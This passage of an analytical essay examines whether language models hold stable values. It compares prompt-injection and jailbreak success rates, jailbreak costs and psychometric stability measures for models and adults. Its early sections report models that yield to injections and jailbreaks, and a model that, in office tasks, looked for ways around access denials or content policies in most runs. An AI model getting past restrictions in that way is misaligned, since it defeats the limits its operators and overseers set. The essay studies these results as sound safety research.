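Resistance clearly improved between successive models, but the figures are hard to compare across developers. Anthropic's card reports that injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, while OpenAI's card reports 27.0%. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different versions of the model. Comparisons within one card can also be biased. OpenAI points out that automated attackers wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. A result of 0% in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are a fair sample.

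Most of these figures concern injections, in which the model obeys the wrong party. Such failures depend more on the model's ability to recognise whose instructions count than on its disposition to avoid harm. On misuse by the user, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent source, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. At 1.4%, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

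Safeguards include filters outside the model, so such figures may be weak evidence of the model's own dispositions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with OpenAI's filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have noticed whether the model itself was disposed to refuse.

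The model's own resistance also depends on the rest of the context. With the same weights, the Opus 4.6 figures for a first attempt range from 0% to 17.8% depending on the setting. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt than with no system prompt. A model can also become more resistant to one kind of disturbance and less resistant to another. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to misuse but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

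### When a cheap change is enough

Suppose two models each comply with one in 1,000 harmful requests. The first does so at random, regardless of wording. The second complies whenever a request ends with a thank-you, as one in 1,000 do, and refuses all others. Their average refusal rates are identical, but an attacker who knows about the thank-you needs only one attempt on the second model.

A tester can tell the two models apart by sending the successful context again. If it works only about once in 1,000 tries, as it will with the first model, the original success was luck. It will work every time with the second model, which therefore has a reliable exception that has nothing to do with harm. The second model is disposed to refuse harmful requests that don't end politely, which is much narrower than valuing people's safety, so critics of model values have a good case here. Their case is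 weaker if the reliable exception is a long and peculiar text that nobody would write by accident, because the pattern then holds almost unchanged across ordinary contexts.

The cost of a jailbreak is a rough guide to how peculiar its text has to be. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. The test covered the models together with their safeguards, so it can't show whether the two stronger results came from the models' dispositions or from the safeguards. The two weaker results are more informative, because both the filters and the models' own refusals must have failed.

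Some exceptions occur without an attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing office work ran into a barrier, such as a denial of access or a content policy. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its usual system-level controls. Still, an access error is a very common change of context and takes little effort to produce. Sol's 64% is therefore better evidence that its respect for restrictions holds only in a narrow range of contexts than a jailbreak that took thousands of attempts would be.

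### Deceit, coercion and intoxication

People also act against their values when someone interferes with them, and we don't usually conclude that they never had those values. A pharmacist who is fooled by a forged prescription still cares about her patients. The same excuse applies to a model that believes a false story about how its answer will be used. The model's excuse may even be stronger, because the pharmacist can call the doctor, while a model in a chat often has only the text to go on. The excuse fails if the model states in its reasoning that the answer will be used to hurt someone and then gives it anyway.

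Coercion differs from deception because the victim knows what she is doing. A clerk who hands over money at gunpoint values the bank's property, but she values her life more. Coercion requires something real to be at stake, and a threat typed into a chat is usually empty. When GPT-3.5 answered political questions after a warning that the user's grandmother would otherwise die, this was closer to deception than to coercion.

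Intoxication seems the closest parallel for jailbreaks that offer no reason. Alcohol changes what people do without giving them a reason to do it, and we hesitate to infer their values from what they say when drunk. But alcohol reaches the brain by a different route from arguments, while reasons, lies and meaningless text all reach a model as tokens in its context. We therefore can't tell a drug-like input from an argument by the route it takes. Adding a vector to the model's activations is more like drugging it, but users of a commercial service can't do that.

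We can also excuse the drunk man because he is usually sober, and because strangers can't make him drunk by speaking to him. A model has to deal with whatever text strangers send it, so being easily swayed by odd text is a more serious fault in a model than a low tolerance for alcohol is in a person. The fault also has wider consequences than one clerk's weakness for a particular lie, because a text that reliably works on one copy of a model works on every copy.

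## Value stability in language models and in adult humans

It should be possible to test whether a model's values are steadier than a person's by measuring both. Psychologists have tracked the values of thousands of adults for years, mostly using three measures of stability. Researchers have since applied the same measures to language models. The models scored poorly on most of them, but some of the comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem.

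### Three measures

Suppose a group of people rate how important tradition is to them, and rate it again some years later. If person $i$ gives it a score of $x_i$ the first time and $y_i$ the second time, rank-order stability is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation between people's tradition scores at two different times is close to 1 if those who cared more about tradition than others the first time still did the second time. Some researchers replace the scores with ranks before calculating the correlation.

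Mean-level stability concerns the group's average. Its usual measure is the standardised mean difference, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar y - \bar x}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person on the same occasion.

Suppose four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a six-point scale. If their later scores are 3, 4, 5 and 6, they have kept their order, and $r = 1$. But the average has risen from 2.5 to 4.5, and since the standard deviation is 1.29, $d$ is about 1.55, a very large change. If their later scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead, the average is still 2.5, so $d = 0$, but the order has reversed and $r = -1$. Either group could therefore appear perfectly stable in a study that reported only one of the two measures.

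Ipsative stability concerns one person's priorities. It uses the correlation formula again, but the sum runs over values instead of people. If $x_{iv}$ and $y_{iv}$ are person $i$'s two scores for value $v$, then

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_v (x_{iv}-\bar x_i)(y_{iv}-\bar y_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_v (x_{iv}-\bar x_i)^2\,\sum_v (y_{iv}-\bar y_i)^2}}$$

and researchers average $r_i$ over everyone in the study. This can also come apart from rank-order stability. Say Anna rates benevolence 6 and power 1, while Ben rates them 5 and 2. Years later Anna rates them 3 and 4, and Ben 2 and 5. Anna still values benevolence more than Ben does, and power less, so the rank order has held. Yet both of them now put power first.

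### Adult values over the years

Much of the research on adults uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts ten values into four broad groups: openness to change (such as stimulation), conservation (such as tradition and security), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). In one version of his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read 40 short descriptions of people, such as a man who finds it important to live in secure surroundings, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale.

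Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the questionnaire to 270 young adults three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, took further figures from that research to compare with ChatGPT. Between the ages of 20 and 28, the average rank-order correlation was 0.66, ranging from 0.51 for security to 0.82 for stimulation. The average importance of conformity changed most, rising by $d = 0.53$. Ipsative stability averaged 0.59, but individuals ranged from −0.30 to 0.89, so at least one person's priorities had partly reversed.

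Older adults' values tend to change less than younger adults'. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. The rank-order correlation over the whole period was 0.47 for baby boomers and 0.34 for millennials, and most of the change in averages occurred among millennials. Across the full sample, rank-order stability was 0.44 and ipsative stability 0.61. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes German data from participants who were about 21 when the surveys began and in their forties by the last two. The rank-order correlation for their conservation values rose from 0.46 between the first two surveys to 0.72 between the last two.

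Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) found in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* that the value priorities of 3,962 adults were highly stable over three years. The pandemic also seems to have changed values little. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, rank-order correlations for the four broad groups of values were between 0.71 and 0.78, and the averages barely moved. The review *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* reports moderate to high rank-order stability across 25 adult samples, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Evidence about whole lives is much scarcer. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier studies that took a true lifespan approach to adult values.

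### Measurement error in the human figures

Questionnaire correlations understate how stable people's values are, because the scores contain errors. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer in a bad mood. With three rounds of testing we can estimate how much this matters. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the scores (the share of their variance that isn't error), and let $t_{12}$ and $t_{23}$ be the true stabilities over the two intervals. If later changes don't depend on earlier ones, the observed correlations should be

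$$r_{12} = \rho\,t_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\,t_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\,t_{12}\,t_{23},$$

which gives $\rho = r_{12}\,r_{23}/r_{13}$. For the young adults this is $0.69 \times 0.77/0.66 \approx 0.805$, and the true eight-year stability is then $0.66/0.805 \approx 0.82$.

The Dutch sample's rank-order correlation was 0.53 after one year and fell only another 0.09 over the next eleven. On similar assumptions, the reliability was about 0.54 and the true twelve-year stability about 0.8, which is close to the figure for the young adults even though the Dutch sample looks much less stable at first. Both calculations are rough because they use averages over many values and assume that every survey was equally reliable.

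The corrected figure better measures how much adults change, but it is probably the wrong one to compare with a model's. It removes the effects of moods and passing circumstances, which are the closest human counterpart to the effects of context. If the model's figure includes every shift caused by a conversation about chess, the human figure should include the shifts caused by a bad morning.

The human figures may also be somewhat too high, because people drop out of long studies. For *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 7,453 Australians at first and 2,875 two years later. Those who stayed were older and cared more about security and less about stimulation. If older people change less, a study that loses its young participants will overstate stability.

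Lake and colleagues also found that people's more important values tended to be more stable. An average over ten values may therefore hide how firmly people hold the few they care about most. The same could be true of a model whose developers trained it extensively for honesty but very little for its attitude to hedonism.

### Characters that grow alike

In 2024, *Stick to your Role!* measured the rank-order and ipsative stability of 21 models. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, prompted by little more than a sentence naming the character. It then talked with a second copy of itself, which played a human user, about chess, a joke, a poem, a grammatical error or the Battle of Hastings. After three generated messages, the model received an item from Schwartz's questionnaire. Each item went into a separate copy of the conversation, so the context never included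 the model's other answers.

The researchers ranked the characters on each value after each conversation and correlated the rankings. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for the real people. GPT-3.5 scored at most 0.20 for Tolkien's characters. Every model scored below the 0.66 for people between 20 and 28. Tolkien's characters should have been easy to rank consistently, because rankings are more stable when individuals differ widely, and Gandalf and Sauron differ far more than two ordinary 20-year-olds.

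The stability of choices varied by task. The best rank-order correlation was 0.31 when the Tolkien characters decided how many coins to give a beggar, and 0.16 when they found a lost bag of gold. It reached 0.68 when the real people decided how much time to devote to religion, perhaps partly because they included two popes, Mother Teresa and Stalin. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence also gave more to the beggar, but the correlation was below 0.3.

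Models without a role were much more stable. Mixtral's ipsative stability across topics was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the young adults over eight years. Three other models exceeded 0.59, including a compressed version of Mixtral, while Llama 2 70B Chat reached 0.47 and Phi-2 reached 0.30. Every model with instruction or chat training had higher ipsative stability than its base version, as we'd expect if post-training installs a default persona.

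The researchers also let Mixtral's conversations run to 43 messages. The rank-order correlation among its Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but their ipsative stability held. It may seem odd that the characters kept their priorities while losing their order. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a character's score for a value is the sum of three parts: a profile that all the characters share, the character's own departure from that profile, and noise that changes with each conversation. If $M$, $A$ and $E$ are the variances of these parts, then roughly

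$$r_{\text{rank}} = \frac{A}{A+E}, \qquad r_{\text{ipsative}} = \frac{M+A}{M+A+E}.$$

The shared profile does not appear in the rank-order formula because it shifts everyone's score by the same amount. With $E = 1$, $M = 3.3$ and $A = 0.72$, the rank-order correlation is 0.42 and the ipsative correlation is 0.80. If the characters lose most of their individuality, so that $A$ falls to 0.19, the rank-order correlation drops to 0.16 but the ipsative correlation drops only to 0.78.

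The rank-order correlation more likely fell to 0.16 because the roles faded into one common profile than because noise increased. Noise could have lowered it that far only if $E$ had risen to about 3.8, which would also have reduced the ipsative correlation from 0.80 to 0.51, but ipsative stability held.

To check this directly, the researchers gave Mixtral the questionnaire with no role and no conversation, and used its average answers as a neutral profile. As conversations grew longer, the characters' profiles moved closer to the neutral one. This return to the default persona can't explain all of the change, because the order of the characters also moved away from what it was before any conversation, and in different directions after different topics.

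### The shift of 5.86 standard deviations

A year earlier, Kovač and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5, a version of ChatGPT, without giving it a role. They varied the topic of the conversation, put a paragraph about a musical genre before each question, or wrote the question in another format, such as computer code. The table compares the results with the human data they collected. The middle column gives the largest change in any value, whether up or down, and the ranges cover different pairs of contexts.

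| What changed between the two tests | Largest $d$ | Average ipsative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People: eight years, from age 20 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| People: reading about how kind others are | 0.53 | not reported |
| Swedish soldiers: six months in Afghanistan | not reported | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT: genre in a paragraph about music | 2.89 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| ChatGPT: topic of conversation | 4.33 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
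| ChatGPT: format of the question | 5.86 | 0.05 to 0.86 |

The largest shift was in power, which became much more important when the questions came as C++ code instead of chat. Its $d$ of 5.86 is eleven times the largest human figure, but the two numbers are in different units. In a human study, $s$ measures how much people differ from one another. ChatGPT is one model, so Kovač and colleagues asked each question with the answer options in 50 different orders and treated each order as a participant. Their $s$ measures how much the answers vary with the order of the options. If the order barely affected a model's answers, $s$ would be close to zero, and even a trivial shift would produce a very large $d$.

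We can roughly convert the $d$ of 5.86 into human units. In another experiment, Kovač and colleagues told the same version of ChatGPT to hold certain values and measured how much its scores varied with the order of the options. The standard deviation was equivalent to 0.4 to 0.6 points on the six-point scale. If order mattered as much in the comparison between chat and C++, the shift there would be 2.4 to 3.4 points. Self-enhancement scores, which include power, had a standard deviation of 0.94 among the Italians in the pandemic study, so the human-scale $d$ would be about 3, far beyond anything in the human data. But if order mattered much less, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the shift would be 0.6 points and the human-scale $d$ also about 0.6, hardly more than for young adults over eight years.

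The ipsative correlations don't have this problem because they aren't divided by a spread across answer orders. The correlation between chat and C++ was 0.05, so ChatGPT's priorities in one format were almost unrelated to its priorities in the other. This shows that the change was real, whatever its size in points. ChatGPT's priorities after paragraphs about gospel correlated at 0.77 with its priorities after paragraphs about heavy metal, which is higher than the correlation between young adults' priorities eight years apart.

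Which model looks most stable also depends on the measure. Kovač and colleagues compared six models across text formats. OpenAssistant's averages shifted least, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the highest rank-order stability, and a LLaMA-based model had the highest ipsative stability.

### Newer models

Evidence about newer models comes mostly from other kinds of test, such as the retest, in which a model answers the same questionnaire more than once. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave personality questionnaires to models and people, and found that the models' scores varied significantly more. They conclude that a model's personality is driven by its input and lacks the long-term stability of a human's.

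Retest results depend heavily on the sampling temperature, though. The figures that Costa and colleagues collected at a low temperature, for variation between roles ($S$) and within a role ($\bar\sigma$), allow a rough estimate of how well the order of their characters would survive a repeat of the same question:

$$r \approx \frac{S^2}{S^2 + \bar\sigma^2}$$

The figures for the Claude models, 0.75 and 0.01, give a value above 0.99. Even the least favourable combination of the DeepSeek figures, 0.70 and 0.31, gives 0.84. Both are well above the 0.53 for the Dutch sample after a year. But in these repeats the model saw the same role and the same question with nothing in between, so they measure sampling noise and show hardly anything about how a conversation affects the answers.

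Gonnermann-Müller's conversations with models from 2024 and 2025 are closer in design to *Stick to your Role!*. In these conversations, the characters' self-ratings held steady while observers saw the roles weaken. If values behave the same way, Schwartz's questionnaire could give recent models high stability scores even as their roles weakened, because it also relies on self-description. The test with the beggar would be more informative, since it is about what the character would do.

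### Who counts as an individual

Rank-order stability requires a population, and there are several ways to build one from a language model. *Stick to your Role!* used characters. Its measure is useful for simulating a crowd, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has values of its own. A model that ignored every role and always answered as the same scrupulous assistant would have completely stable values, but its characters would have no lasting differences, so $A$ and the rank-order correlation would both be zero. The researchers conclude that the models show "sub-human value stability". This is a fair description of the characters, but it doesn't follow for the default persona. They also acknowledge that an assistant might be safer if it did not express different values in different roles.

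Kovač and colleagues used answer orders as the population in their rank-order tests of ChatGPT. The tests measured whether an order that produced a high score for benevolence after one conversation also did so after another. The average correlations were between 0.36 and 0.54, which they consider larger changes than those in people. But the order of the options shouldn't affect a model's values. An ideal model would score the same under every order, leaving no ranking to preserve, so a low correlation isn't a sign of instability. Treating separate runs of one model as individuals has the same problem, because the runs share the same weights and, if they also start from the same context, differ only by chance.

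The closest match to the human studies would be a population of different models. One could rank 20 models by how much they value tradition and check whether the ranking holds when the topic changes. The 21 models in *Stick to your Role!* could have served as this population, but the paper correlates characters instead. Even then, the result would depend on how much the models differ. A human correlation of 0.66 means that the variance between people, $A$, is about 1.9 times the noise variance, $E$. If the differences between models were half as large as those between people, $A$ would be a quarter as large. With the same noise, the correlation would fall to 0.33, even though no model was less stable than a person.

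Ipsative stability avoids these problems because it needs only one individual, and the default persona can be that individual. It does need a baseline, however. People everywhere tend to rank benevolence high and power low, so even two strangers' priorities will usually be somewhat alike. The Dutch data allow a rough estimate. Among older women with less education, the average scores for the nine values in that survey had a variance of 0.50. Individual differences and measurement error together add about 0.48 to the variance of a typical person's scores. Two strangers from this group would then correlate at about

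$$\frac{0.50}{0.50+0.48} \approx 0.5,$$

and the average correlation of a Dutch person with her own earlier self was only 0.61.

A model that reproduced the profile most common in human writing could therefore score well without having priorities of its own. Mixtral's 0.84 is good evidence that its priorities didn't change much between topics. To show that they were specific to Mixtral, a study would have to find that they resembled Mixtral's priorities in other conversations more than they resembled other models' priorities.

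### Changes of topic and years of life

*Stick to your Role!* argues that its comparison favours the models, because the people had years of development in which to change, while the models had only a short conversation about something irrelevant. It concludes that a lower score would show that a model is less stable than a human, but a higher score wouldn't show that it is more stable. This caution is sensible because the 0.59 for 20-year-olds covers eight years that may have included a first job, a move or a marriage, so Mixtral's 0.84 doesn't show that it is steadier than they are.

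The argument depends, though, on years being a more severe test than a change of topic for both humans and models. They aren't for a model with fixed weights, since eight years alone would change nothing that the three measures could detect. Human studies change the date and keep much the same setting, usually a survey form, while the experiments with models keep the weights the same and change the setting. Each design applies the kind of change that is likely to shift its subjects' values.

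A conversation about chess is also a larger share of a simulated Gandalf's history than of a person's. A person has decades of memories about other things, while the simulated Gandalf has whatever the weights hold about Gandalf and one sentence saying that he is Gandalf. This helps to explain why the characters faded, but the fading is still a problem for anyone who relies on a model to stay in character.

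The best human comparison in these studies for the effect of a short text comes from experiments that tried to change people's values on the spot. In one, people aged 18 to 21 read a scientific account of how others are much more compassionate and helpful than most of us realise, and their benevolence rose by 0.53 standard deviations. In another, teenagers watched a 33-minute film about nature and adventure, and their conformity fell by 0.52 standard deviations. A few minutes of reading thus changed one value as much as any value changed over eight years of early adulthood. So people's answers are more sensitive to context than the long-term studies suggest, though it is unclear how long such changes last.

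The text and the film in these experiments were meant to change people's values in a particular direction, while the models' conversation about grammar wasn't meant to change any, so we would expect it to have a smaller effect. Yet ChatGPT's priorities after talking about grammar and after telling a joke correlated at only 0.40, which would be remarkable in an adult over the same few minutes. The evidence against value stability in the models of 2023 therefore seems strong, even without an exact human equivalent.

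A fairer test would put people and models through the same procedure. Each person would chat with a stranger about chess or poetry for a few minutes and then fill in the questionnaire. Some weeks later, when they had mostly forgotten their answers, they would do the same with a different topic. The models would have the same conversations. Both groups would answer all the items in one sitting, because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones.

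A series of model versions released under one name is the natural counterpart to the passing of years in an adult's life. Researchers could give each version the same questionnaire in the same contexts and calculate how its priorities differed from the previous version's. *Stick to your Role!* included two versions of GPT-3.5 released a few months apart. It compared how stable they were but not whether they had the same values. The newer version was slightly less stable in all the experiments, which the researchers tentatively attribute to further alignment training.

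## Separating a model's own tendencies from the effects of context

To separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of context, researchers have to test many models in the same contexts and ask each question more than once. If they test only one model, they can't tell whether other models would have changed in the same way. They also need more than one context to find out whether the differences between models persist when the context changes.

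### Four sources of variation

Let $Y_{mcr}$ be the score of model $m$ in context $c$ on repeat $r$, where the score might be how strongly the model favours telling a painful truth. We can write it as

$$Y_{mcr} = \mu + M_m + C_c + I_{mc} + E_{mcr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $M_m$ is how far the model's average is from $\mu$, and $C_c$ is how far the context shifts all the models together. The interaction, $I_{mc}$, is the effect specific to that model in that context. The residual, $E_{mcr}$, varies between repeats and comes mostly from sampling. Separating the interaction from the residual requires repeats.

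Suppose model A refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time in chats and 50% of the time in coding tasks, while model B refuses it 60% and 80% of the time. Both average 70%, so neither is more inclined to refuse overall. The average across the two models is 75% in chats and 65% in coding tasks. If context affected both models alike, each would have those two rates. The interaction between model and context is the deviation from those rates. A is 15 points above them in chats and 15 points below in coding tasks, and B is the reverse.

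Variance decomposition estimates how much each source contributes to the total variation in scores. Take an invented study in which the model accounts for 0.30 of the variance, the context for 0.10, the interaction for 0.40 and the residual for 0.20. Someone now ranks the models by asking each of them one question in one context. The context's general effect drops out, because it raises or lowers every model equally. The models' own tendencies therefore account for

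$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.40+0.20} = \frac{0.30}{0.90} \approx 33\%$$

of the variance that determines the ranking. If the ranking uses each model's average over 20 contexts, the interaction and the residual shrink to a twentieth, and the share becomes

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.60/20} = \frac{0.30}{0.33} \approx 91\%.$$

Asking the question 20 times in a single context would help much less, because it would shrink only the residual, to 0.01. The share would then be $0.30/0.71$, or 42%.

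These shares are also the correlations we should expect between two rankings. Rankings from two single contexts would correlate at about 0.33, and rankings averaged over two separate sets of 20 contexts at about 0.91. A critic of model values can therefore correctly cite this study as evidence that a change of context reshuffles the models, and a defender can correctly cite it as evidence that models differ in lasting ways. A company choosing a model for a million varied conversations should care mostly about the average. Averaging doesn't make any single answer steadier, so a user about to have one conversation should care about what happens in that context.

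Part of the interaction between model and context comes from the model itself. If model A reliably refuses more in chats than in coding tasks, that pattern comes from its weights and will be the same next year. In the invented study, 0.70 of the variance comes from such lasting features of the models, and 0.40 of that consists of conditional tendencies. A conditional tendency is evidence against a model having a value only if the value gives no reason for the condition.

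### 106 models in 625 contexts

*Do LLMs Have Values?* comes close to this design. The researchers put 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, to 106 models in 625 contexts, or about 150,000 queries per model. The contexts described situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy, with five levels of each ($5^4 = 625$ combinations). The researchers converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores from 0 to 1 on Schwartz's ten values.

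The ten scores may not measure exactly the values they are named after. Five language models labelled each survey question with the values it measures, and a majority vote settled the labels. All five linked the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to us, seems at least as apt. A high stimulation score may therefore reflect something other than a love of novelty.

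The researchers describe a paradox of "swing", the tendency of a model's answers to fluctuate, and "rigidity", a pull toward particular stances that resists correction. They demonstrate both mainly with the test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in a tweet. Each model answered every item five times, and its answers varied on more than half of the items. To measure rigidity, the researchers subtracted accuracy from consistency (the share of runs that gave the most common answer), which gave 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.

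This gap shows that the models often repeated a wrong answer, as a person who always guessed a red heart would. Nobody corrected the models between runs, so the gap isn't evidence that they resisted correction. Emoji prediction also has little to do with values, so the evidence for rigid values has to come from elsewhere in the study.

To explain how values shift, the researchers propose a framework of three factors:

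$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}_P + \Delta\mathbf{v}_E + \Delta\mathbf{v}_C + \boldsymbol\varepsilon.$$

The Prior, $\mathbf{v}_P$, is the model's ten scores when it answers directly with an empty system prompt. The Environment term is the shift that a described situation produces, and the Cognition term is the shift that step-by-step reasoning produces. The last term is the remainder, including any interaction between the other factors. The equation adds up shifts within one model and doesn't divide variance between models and contexts, as a variance decomposition could. It also treats the Prior as the model's real starting point, although an empty system prompt is itself a context.

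Descriptions of social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and descriptions of hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. The effect of a pressure usually levelled off as the pressure increased, so a curve fitted better than a straight line for every value. Step-by-step reasoning had small average effects, the largest of which was a 0.056 rise in hedonism. It also made models about 12% less sensitive to situations overall, though 13% more sensitive to descriptions of risk.

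### Which values yield to a prompt

The researchers then tried to shift each value in two small models from 2024, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used prompts, guided reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning, and counted a method as effective if the shift was comparable to typical differences between nations. The table gives some of the shifts on a second dataset, for prompts and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which changes the weights.

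| Value | Llama, prompt | Llama, DPO | Qwen, prompt | Qwen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Benevolence | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Power | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Universalism | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Conformity | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Security | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The researchers conclude that prompts can shift most values, but that power and tradition are "deeply rooted" and need training. The evidence is weak for tradition and weaker for power. Tradition was the only value that prompts did not shift enough to count as a success in either model, and it fell just short, since a shift of 0.22 in Qwen's conformity did count. Prompts moved power by a third of the scale. The researchers classed it as needing training partly because fine-tuning moved it further, but elsewhere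 they cite Qwen's power score, which a prompt moved from 0.44 to 0.85, as an example of a value that prompts can shift.

The framework was meant to predict the least resource-intensive method that would work, and it did so in 14 of 20 cases. A prompt alone was enough in 17 of the 20, so always recommending a prompt would have been more accurate. This weakens the case for a rigid core, at least in small models. But an instruction to express a value has a stronger effect than a change in wording or an irrelevant topic would, so the result mainly shows how readily these models follow instructions.

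### One model's spread and a nation's

*Do LLMs Have Values?* claims that models have "crystallized" into a narrow core of values, more ordered than any human population. It represents each model as a cloud of points, one for each context, and each nation as a cloud with one point for each person. In 11 of 21 representative models, the cloud was tighter than that of the least varied nation.

That is barely half of the models, and the spread in a nation's scores also measures something different from the spread in a model's. A nation's scores vary mostly because its people differ from one another, while a model's vary because the same weights respond differently to different contexts. Suppose people's average scores on some value differ with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each person's own score varies across circumstances with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance in a national survey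 is then $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$. A model whose score varies across contexts with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of only 0.04, so it would look much more stable than the nation even though its score varies twice as much as any one citizen's.

A model's cloud should be compared with the answers one person would give to the survey in 625 imagined situations, and a nation should be compared with all 106 models together.

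Differences between models are easier to interpret. On the researchers' two-dimensional map of values, Claude Opus 4.6 had a spread of 0.48 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a spread of 0.45, while no other model in the main comparison exceeded 0.23. Distances on such maps are only approximate. Still, Trhlik and colleagues used a completely different test and found that Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of their five models.

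The study's better evidence for lasting tendencies comes from averages. Differences in average scores, rather than in spread, accounted for about 92% of the squared gap between models and nations. An average over 625 contexts is unlikely to be an accident of wording. But every context was a short description of a situation followed by a survey question, so the average may not hold when a model is writing an essay or running software.

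### Utilities fitted to choices

Another approach is to infer a model's values from many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually took ten samples per prompt at temperature 1.

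They then looked for a scale that would explain the choices. They assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around a mean $m$ with variance $s^2$, and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. For outcomes $x$ and $y$, the average difference $D$ and its standard deviation $S$ are

$$D = m_x - m_y, \qquad S = \sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then $\Phi(D/S)$, the area under a standard normal curve up to $D/S$. Suppose all the variances are 0.5 and the means of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 2, 1 and 0. The formula predicts that the model will choose $x$ over $y$ 84% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 84% of the time, and $x$ over $z$ 98% of the time. If the model matched the first two predictions but mostly chose $z$ over $x$, no set of means could fit all three results.

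The largest models were far more coherent in this sense than chance would predict. If coin tosses settled every pair of outcomes, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, with $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Those models are now old, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer ones, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted scales predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

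But a coherent scale in one context doesn't show that the model has the same scale in others. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of Donald Trump. One set of weights can evidently produce very different rankings, and a model that plays several politicians well will give coherent answers as each of them. Coherent answers are evidence that something organises them, but that could be a persona in the context.

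### What framing does to a utility

Mazeika and colleagues found that the order of the options sometimes decided a model's answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A", the first option, in either order. It always picked the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and always picked the car when the sum fell to $1,000. They infer that always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted scales much better at predicting new choices. Their interpretation is convincing, but the averaging also removes an effect of context before coherence is measured. The resulting scale describes the average over both orders, whereas an application that asks only once gets whichever option is listed first in these cases.

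Longer contexts seemed to matter little. When the researchers put the questions after long extracts from software engineering tasks, the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated with the originals. Trhlik and colleagues found much larger effects when the choice itself was part of an article or a vlog script. The difference may be due partly to the choice of statistic and partly to the type of context, since a bug report contains nothing about how to weigh human lives.

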